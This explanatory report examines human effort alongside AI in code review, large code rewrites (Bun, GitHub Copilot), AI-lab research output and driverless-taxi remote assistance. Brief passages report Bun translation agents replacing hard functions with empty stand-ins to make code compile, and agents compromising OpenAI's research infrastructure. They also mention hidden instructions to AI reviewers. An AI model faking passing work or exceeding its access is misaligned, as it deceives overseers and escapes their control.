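Maintainers do part of the checking that contributors used to do before submitting a change. This is burden shifting, and in open source the maintainers are often unpaid. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the share of one-time contributors' changes that were merged was about 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. They also cite a count that found rules on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Most of these rules allowed AI, but 74 percent required a person to be involved.

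Projects can also use AI to review code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Reviews that an agent started led to faster decisions in projects that had introduced AI reviewers gradually or had moved quickly to agents. Review quality did not improve, and most combinations of people and AI showed more warning signs than people working alone. These signs include changes of more than 500 lines, descriptions with missing context, and authors who repeatedly rely on the same reviewer. They concern how a review was conducted, so they don't show that more bugs got through.

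### Code that runs and code a maintainer would accept

How much review people can safely drop depends on what problems they would have caught. Older tests of coding ability can't measure this because they only check whether the code works. FrontierCode, which Cognition introduced in June 2026, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code.

More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls some requirements "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. If it passes them all, its score depends on how many of the less serious requirements, such as readability, it meets.

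One task shows the difference between working and acceptable code. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users would have seen the right text, but if a developer later changed the function, perhaps to send warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

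The gap between the two standards was large in mid-2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether code works, and 29.3 percent on FrontierCode. FrontierCode's stricter grading accounts for only part of the gap, because the tasks also differ.

In October Cognition replaced the test with FrontierCode 2.0, whose model solutions change 89 percent more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

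A score of 49.1 percent means that at least 49.1 percent of the solutions passed every blocker, and probably more did, because failed solutions score zero and no solution can score more than 100. Maintainers would therefore probably reject less than the remaining 50.9 percent. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the failure rate is a poor guide to an ordinary week's work.

The test doesn't measure human time either. A reviewer who spots the problem with the warnings can explain it in a sentence, and the agent can correct it within minutes. Most of the human effort is in noticing the problem. If half of all changes contain a blocker and a reviewer can't tell which without reading them, the reviewer has to read every change, including those that turn out to be fine.

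### Should a person approve every change?

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. Reviews are supposed to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge through the team and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing. In his view, agents can now do all of this faster and at lower cost. He considers the common compromise, in which AI writes the code and a person must approve it, the worst arrangement. Subtle errors are hard to see in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and the queue of changes awaiting review still grows.

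The company's records support the part about the compromise, since reviewers there did respond to the extra volume mostly with silent approvals. The evidence that agents can replace good reviewers is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies on tests of whether code works and on studies of earlier AI reviewers. The most useful evidence for his case may be that reverts did not rise at the company after AI took over much of the reviewing, although people may have kept reading the riskiest changes.

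Reviewers say they want more evidence for AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4 percent | 43.9 percent |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5 percent | 55.2 percent |
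| Would pause a review if it was unclear who owned the code | 14.6 percent | 29.3 percent |

Overall, 61.1 percent said they needed more evidence for AI-written changes. They put less weight on passing tests, since the same agent may have written both the code and the tests. They also wanted to know who would be responsible for the code later. A reviewer can ask a colleague who wrote a change why a line is there, but a colleague who only passed on an agent's work may not know.

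When the queue is long, reviewers may not work the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, some labelled as human work and some as AI work. The label made no clear difference, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. That supports Monperrus's doubts about human reviewers more than it supports the survey answers.

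The two sides disagree less than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated software where a named person must be accountable. The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence beyond automatic tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

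Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect and an AI reviewer catches 70 percent of them, leaving 30. A second, equally good AI reviewer would reduce these to nine if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but would leave all 30 if it missed the same defects. Monperrus recommends combining reviewers built on different models, and specialised ones for security. He also concedes that there is no complete defence against someone hiding instructions to an AI reviewer inside a change, a particular danger for projects that accept code from strangers.

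Even a team that follows his advice may not spend less time reviewing than it did before AI. Suppose it used to spend 100 hours a month on reviews, and the number of changes has since tripled. Reviewing them all the old way would take 300 hours. If AI approves four fifths of them, and each of the rest takes people twice as long as the average change, people still spend 120 hours a month on reviews. Averaged over all changes, human review time per change has fallen by 60 percent, but the team spends 20 more hours a month than before.

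## Large code rewrites and AI laboratories: when AI does most of the work

Reviewing new code takes people a long time partly because someone has to decide what the code should do. When a team translates a program into another programming language, the new program should do what the old one did, and automatic tests can check much of that. In 2026 two companies had AI agents do most of such a translation, and people seem to have spent a small fraction of the hours that translating by hand would have taken. AI laboratories also have AI write most of their code, but their researchers' output has probably grown much less than the amount of code.

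### Bun: a new program in 11 days

Bun, which Anthropic has owned since December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

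In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes the human part of the work. Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which Sumner read and then tried out on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched up to 64 copies of Claude work. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions and let the agents fix the faulty code.

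Two early problems show why someone had to watch the work. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began interfering with one another's unsaved work. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux has more than 60,000 tests and makes almost 1.4 million comparisons. The team had written the suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and by the eleventh day every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running,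 tried some commands and merged the new code.

Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but nobody could have read all of it in that time. The change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to read them.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, or roughly 5,400 hours. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day for the 11 days, that is 132 hours, or about 2.4 percent of the engineers' estimated time. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices.

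That percentage doesn't include the work that followed. The new version introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction placed inside a safety check, while Rust dropped the whole check from the released version. Another regression came from a temporary number an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

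The team fixed all 19, went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a system that continuously feeds Bun unusual inputs. Claude proposes repairs for the faults it finds, and people review them. If all this took three people a month of full-time work, the total would still be about 11 percent of Sumner's estimate for doing the job by hand.

Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is a guess about work nobody did. Some outside evidence suggests that the result was usable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic's customers had used the Rust version since June.

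Sumner also says that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. Anthropic therefore saved whatever time the team would have spent on those bugs, rather than 5,400 hours of paid work, and got a better program.

### GitHub: one component at a time

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its AI assistant, Copilot, and manages its tools and calls to AI models. Agents translated the software from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the rewrite, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He put the cost at about $120,000 for AI and three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He estimated that a whole team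 would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Toub's three weeks don't include the colleagues' time. Suppose five colleagues each spent a quarter of their time on the project throughout. Together with Toub, they would have spent about 850 hours, or about 9 percent of the 9,000 hours a team of five would work in a year. That share is still very small, though it is several times the share for Toub's three weeks alone.

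The team replaced one component at a time while the rest of the old program kept running. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests and lists automatic tests and human review as the checks. The 800,000 lines of code average more than 6,000 per pull request, which would take more than 20 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. The human review was therefore probably selective, and Jovanović notes that no person read all of the code.

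GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so a fault in a new component could show up while most of the program was still the old one. With no single launch, nobody could count the repairs made after it, as Sumner did for Bun. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss an old program's untested and undocumented behaviour, which users may depend on.

A smaller project used a stricter check. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who translated part of a JavaScript engine from C++ into 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and required the old and new programs to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer found no regressions. However, a program of this size would have had only about one regression at Bun's rate, so the result doesn't prove that the stricter check worked better. The developer also steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and estimated that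 the job would have taken "multiple months" by hand. The saving was therefore large, but probably smaller than Bun's.

### What a complete test saves

Automatic tests save the time people would spend checking, and they save more by letting the agent try again without involving a person. Suppose a team has 1,000 files to translate, each file takes two hours by hand, and an agent has a 60 percent chance of getting a file right on each attempt. The table compares several arrangements.

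| Arrangement | Human hours |
|---|---|
| People translate every file | 2,000 |
| The agent tries once, and a person spends 15 minutes checking each file and redoes the failures | 1,050 |
| Tests find every failure, and the agent gets up to five attempts | 20 |
| The same, but 50 of the files are beyond the agent however often it tries | 120 |
| Five attempts, but the tests miss 2 percent of faulty files, and each takes five hours to repair later | 84 |

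The agent is equally good in the second and third rows. With five independent attempts, it fails on about 1 percent of the files, so people have to handle ten. The tests remove nearly all the verification and the retries nearly all the exceptions.

The last row shows the weakness of this approach. About 13 faulty files pass, compared with eight if the agent tried only once, because each retry is another chance for the tests to miss a fault. Bun's regressions were faults of this kind, in code that had passed every test.

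Good tests also take a lot of work to write. If each of Bun's tests took ten minutes to write, the suite took about 10,000 hours, almost twice Sumner's estimate for translating the program by hand. Bun's developers needed the tests anyway, so it makes sense not to count those hours as part of the rewrite. A company with an old, poorly tested program would have to write tests first.

### What eight times as much code means for research

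Most of the code in an AI laboratory has no older version to compare it with, and writing code is only part of the work there. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much more research that increase would produce.

Kwa began with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

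research output = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. Other work includes thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, and Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed it up. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight.

The formula makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. For example, a researcher might run 20 quick experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run. Economists measure how easily one kind of work replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, and high when one easily replaces the other, as with butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that σ is 1, so Kwa repeated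 the calculation with other values.

| σ | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 percent | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 percent | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50 percent | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes because each row must produce the same eightfold rise in code. Researchers could reach that rise by coding extremely fast for a small part of the day, or by coding somewhat faster for nearly all of it. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time on code.

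The estimate depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 1.87 times the output if that share was 30 percent and 4.29 times if it was 70 percent. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and describes the uncertainty as substantial.

The answer under Amdahl's law would be lower than in any row of the table. Suppose every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, each taking half the time, and coding becomes eight times as fast. Researchers would then produce 1.78 times as much research and 1.78 times as much code, since they would have no use for more code. Even if coding took no time, both would only double. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that code is replacing other kinds of work, or that much of the new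 code is worth less than the old.

Kwa relies mainly on the first explanation but takes the second seriously. AI may write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial with experienced developers, finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when developers could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, the real increase is about 4.4 times. In that case, a version of the model that separates important code from less important code gives 1.84 to 2.08 times as much research. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for following long agent runs and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. Some researchers may also write more code than is useful because it has become fun.

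Kwa concludes that output per researcher has probably more than doubled, and gives 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Help from AI with other work would raise the figure. Kwa describes the assumptions and the conclusion as personal opinions that others at METR disagree with, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

If the figure of 2.5 is right, a given amount of research still takes 40 percent of the human hours it took before, although people write very little of the code by hand. The laboratory's overall progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which 2.83 times as much output per researcher makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its gain from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

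### Which research tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had chosen to delegate these tasks, so the figure does not mean that agents did 46 percent of all research.

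Success rates varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. The rate was only 25 percent for tasks that involved writing model-serving code, the software that answers users' requests.

The difference in human hours could be even larger if the tasks with low success rates are also harder to check. The table assumes 100 tasks of each kind, each taking three hours by hand, or 300 hours per kind. The checking times are invented.

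| Kind of task | Completed unaided | Time to check each result | Human hours, including failed tasks done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent | 5 minutes | 71 |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46 percent | 30 minutes | 212 |
| Code that serves models | 25 percent | 45 minutes | 300 |

On these assumptions, agents save three quarters of the labour on monitoring and none on code that serves models. The table uses a pessimistic assumption about failures, because it gives the agent no credit for a half-finished task. In practice, researchers often step in and then let the agent continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites earlier OpenAI data showing that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might take a minute or an hour, so we can't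 tell from this how much labour was left.

The success rates may also be too high. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from that earlier data. Those tasks probably take people the longest to judge. Success rates also leave out the time people spend on incidents. In July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and some of the work resumed only under tighter restrictions.

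Agents are improving fast at this kind of work, and their abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But finishing delegated tasks is easier than doing research from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

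Epoch AI tried to measure how much work engineers finish in a day. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used three AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

| Period | Days on which contributors merged code | Days with 12 or more hours of estimated work | Days with 24 or more |
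|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 101 | 14.9 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 422 | 7.1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | 913 | 18.0 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 844 | 25.1 percent | 8.2 percent |

In the last period, one day in 12 contained more work than an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours. Such days have become much more common, although the 2 percent figure for early 2025 represents only two days. On three quarters of the days in 2026, the estimate was below 12 hours, which a person could have managed in a long day. The estimates leave out reviews and code elsewhere, which may have taken up part of the contributors' time on those days.

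The estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also describes them as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### Cheap checks, clear goals and second attempts

The rewrites had three advantages that much laboratory work lacks. The old program defined the goal, tests could check the result with little effort, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time.

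A team that loses the first advantage may find that the tests don't help much. Engineer's Codex argues that new products are harder for agents than rewrites because nobody can fully specify in advance how a complex system should work or how a screen should feel. An agent's code can pass every test for a new feature that customers turn out not to want. Even a rewrite can have this problem if the result must suit people's taste. A core team of six engineers took 12 weeks to rebuild Shopify's Shop app. We can't tell how much time AI saved without knowing how long the work would have taken by hand.

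Trying again helps only if the first attempt does no lasting harm. When copies of Claude disturbed one another's work on Bun, Sumner changed their instructions and let them resume. A training run is harder to repeat because it takes weeks and a lot of computing power, so someone at the laboratory will want to check the code before the run starts. If an error at a benefits office leaves a family without insurance for a month, the office can't undo that month by correcting the error later.

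The example office could get some of the same advantages by running its software on old applications whose correct outcomes it already knows. It could then finish the 352-application test described earlier overnight instead of in more than four months, provided that the forms and rules haven't changed since then and the clerks decided the old cases correctly.

This would still leave the office worse off than Bun's developers. A translated program is one product that a team can test thoroughly and then copy millions of times, whereas every new application is a different case with no recorded answer. If the software got 2 percent of the old files wrong, the office would expect one or two mistakes in the next 80 applications, and the clerks could not tell from the test which applications to reread.

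## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A driverless taxi's software can often detect that a scene is unclear, stop the car and send a question to a remote assistant. The clerks in the example office get no such warning about which finished applications to reread. The taxi company needs assistants who can answer quickly, but far fewer people than it would need to put a driver in every car.

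### A driver in every car, or one person for many

Suppose a taxi ride takes half an hour of a driver's time, including the trip to the pickup. A car that drives itself 99 percent of the time leaves 18 seconds of human work per ride. But if someone has to sit ready to take over within a second, as in the earlier example, the company still needs a person for the full half hour.

If the car can stop and wait, one remote assistant can serve many cars, giving the 18 seconds of help per ride. For 400,000 rides a week, that help adds up to 2,000 hours, enough to keep 12 people busy around the clock. Drivers would need 200,000 hours for the same rides.

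Remote assistance works only if the vehicle stays safe when nobody answers. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote specialist responds (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

### One request, step by step

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its explainer *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The explainer and Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describe what happens next.

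1. The car's software can't tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to Waymo's remote assistance centres. It keeps analysing the scene, and in the vast majority of cases it settles the question before a person answers.
2. If it doesn't, the question goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened just before.
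4. The agent marks the closed lane. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.
5. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross the proposed path.
6. The agent goes back to a common pool and takes the next question from any car in the fleet.

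An answer takes a matter of seconds on average. If the car still can't continue, Waymo sends a roadside crew to collect it.

The procedure failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, which is illegal. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The final check in step 5 didn't catch the mistake. That check is most useful against dangers the sensors can detect, such as the cyclist, but here the car had sent the question because its software couldn't interpret the bus's signals.

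Agents also can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't notice, because they don't watch the cars between requests. On 17 November 2026, California's motor vehicle regulator ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Two weeks later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

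### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars.

Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If a driver would have needed half an hour for each ride, remote assistance takes about 6 percent of the original labour, including the time agents spend waiting for a request.

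The figure of 43 cars per agent overstates each agent's workload, because many of the cars are parked, charging or under repair. If the cars average 20 miles an hour when they move, a fleet that drives four million miles a week has only about 1,200 cars moving at a time, or about 17 per agent.

The ratio also counts people on duty rather than people on the payroll. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 294 employees working 40 hours a week, or about one for every ten cars, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Taxis with drivers also need several employees per position, though, since a cab that runs day and night needs more than four drivers.

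The largest omission from the count of 70 remote agents is the fleet's other workers. Waymo told Markey that remote agents are "a relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet. Mechanics repair the cars, other workers clean them and prepare them for passengers, guards protect the depots, and professional drivers test the technology. Waymo (2026) also told California regulators about a passenger support team and a team of incident managers available at all hours. The 70 agents do include the Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing.

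Waymo doesn't say how many people do these other jobs. If five of them were on duty for every remote agent, the service would use 70,560 hours of human work a week, or 35 percent of the drivers' 200,000. Some of that work is not new, because ordinary taxis also need cleaning and repairs. Drivers often do the cleaning and refuelling, so a fair comparison would add those hours to the drivers' total.

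Some work also falls on people Waymo doesn't employ. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer at the scene of a shooting who had to get into a Waymo car, turn off its automatic driving with the company's help and park the car in a garage. This took less than three minutes, at a time when the officer had more urgent things to do.

### What seven companies told a senator

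In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. The table combines their reply letters with *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the answers. The last column gives the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent, in milliseconds.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Signal delay |
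|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100 to 140 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
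| Waymo | Give advice; a few can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Give advice or suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

Waymo said it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Of the seven arrangements, only Tesla's direct control lets a remote person actually drive, which makes Tesla more sensitive to signal delays. When a remote assistant only answers a question, an extra tenth of a second matters little because the answer takes several seconds anyway.

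Markey's office is most critical of Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. They need a local driving licence but not an American one, and the office argues that they may not know US road rules. It also asks whether the agent in the school bus incident had a US licence. That agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against the overseas staff.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as a trade secret, although the public figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles give about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Its staffing sets a rough upper limit on how many questions agents answer. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, while the fleet drives about 24,000 miles. That is about one answer every three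 miles, and the real rate must be lower unless answers take much less time.

### Has the remaining work shrunk?

The usual comparison is with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, which stopped its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The following month, Cruise told CNBC that its cars sent a request for help every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, an agent with 17 cars would be busy about half the time and on standby for the rest.

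Remote staffing per moving car may hardly have changed between Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in early 2026. Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 cars per agent seems to count only cars in operation. Counted the same way, Waymo's 43 cars per agent falls to an estimated 17 if the cars are assumed to travel at 20 miles an hour, or 23 at 15 miles an hour. The two companies' agents may also have had different duties, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

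Cruise had many workers besides its remote assistants. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the company had 1.5 operations workers per car. A company can therefore remove every driver and still employ more people than it has cars, at least while its fleet is small and many of the jobs don't depend on fleet size.

The ratio of cars to remote assistants has changed more in China. Guidance from China's transport ministry in December 2023 required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. In 2025 Pony.ai, one of the larger Chinese operators, said it was aiming for 30 cars per remote assistant by the end of the year. Part of that tenfold difference arises because the first figure is a cautious legal minimum for staffing and the second is a company's target.

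There is less evidence about the requests themselves. Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no numbers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. It gave only these shares, which don't show how much the total changed. The total would have fallen by 89 percent if all other requests had stayed at the same rate, but those requests may have increased instead. Motional's cars also usually have a person on board, according to Markey's office.

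Fewer requests for remote help per mile do not necessarily mean fewer per ride. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of its miles there now carry no passenger. An empty car can still need help with a confusing set of cones, so additional empty miles add to the human work behind each ride.

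### When hundreds of cars ask at once

Remote assistance takes little labour because a car can usually stop and wait, each request is brief, and any agent can help any car they are trained for. Sharing agents saves standby time only when the cars need help at different times.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of an agent's time after every 49 minutes of driving. Their requests keep 20 agents busy on average. With 30 agents, only about one request in 40 waits, usually for a few seconds. Now suppose the power fails in part of the city, and 300 of the cars need a minute of help after every five minutes of driving. Answering everyone promptly would take more than 64 agents. With 30, each request waits about ten minutes, even from cars outside the blackout, and the 300 cars stand still for more than two thirds of the time.

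Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

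According to Waymo's filing to the California regulators, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for remote assistance began to far exceed the usual volume. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

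Its cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in those 11 hours, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as traffic. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to go and move the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Each of these cases probably took far longer than a remote answer, so a small share of the stops may have caused most of the human work.

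The city's staff did part of that work. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another out of the way before they could put out the substation fire.

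Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. More agents would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared every street. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so someone had to work out which to free first. Agents who handle each car as a separate request can't easily do that.

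A worse failure followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Gioino (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure". A passenger quoted in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* said the car had stopped in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides, and the emergency call system didn't work. Stopping to wait for help was not safe on such a road, and too many people needed help at once. China later suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

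An operator could employ enough agents for the worst hour of the year, but most would be on standby nearly all the time. It is cheaper to reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo now marks areas without power on its system so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, 30 agents could cope if the 300 cars drove for 30 minutes between requests instead of five. Zoox reduces the number of cars available for rides when its remote staff are too busy.

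Waymo's changes deal with power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. On the Fourth of July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after a storm because several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

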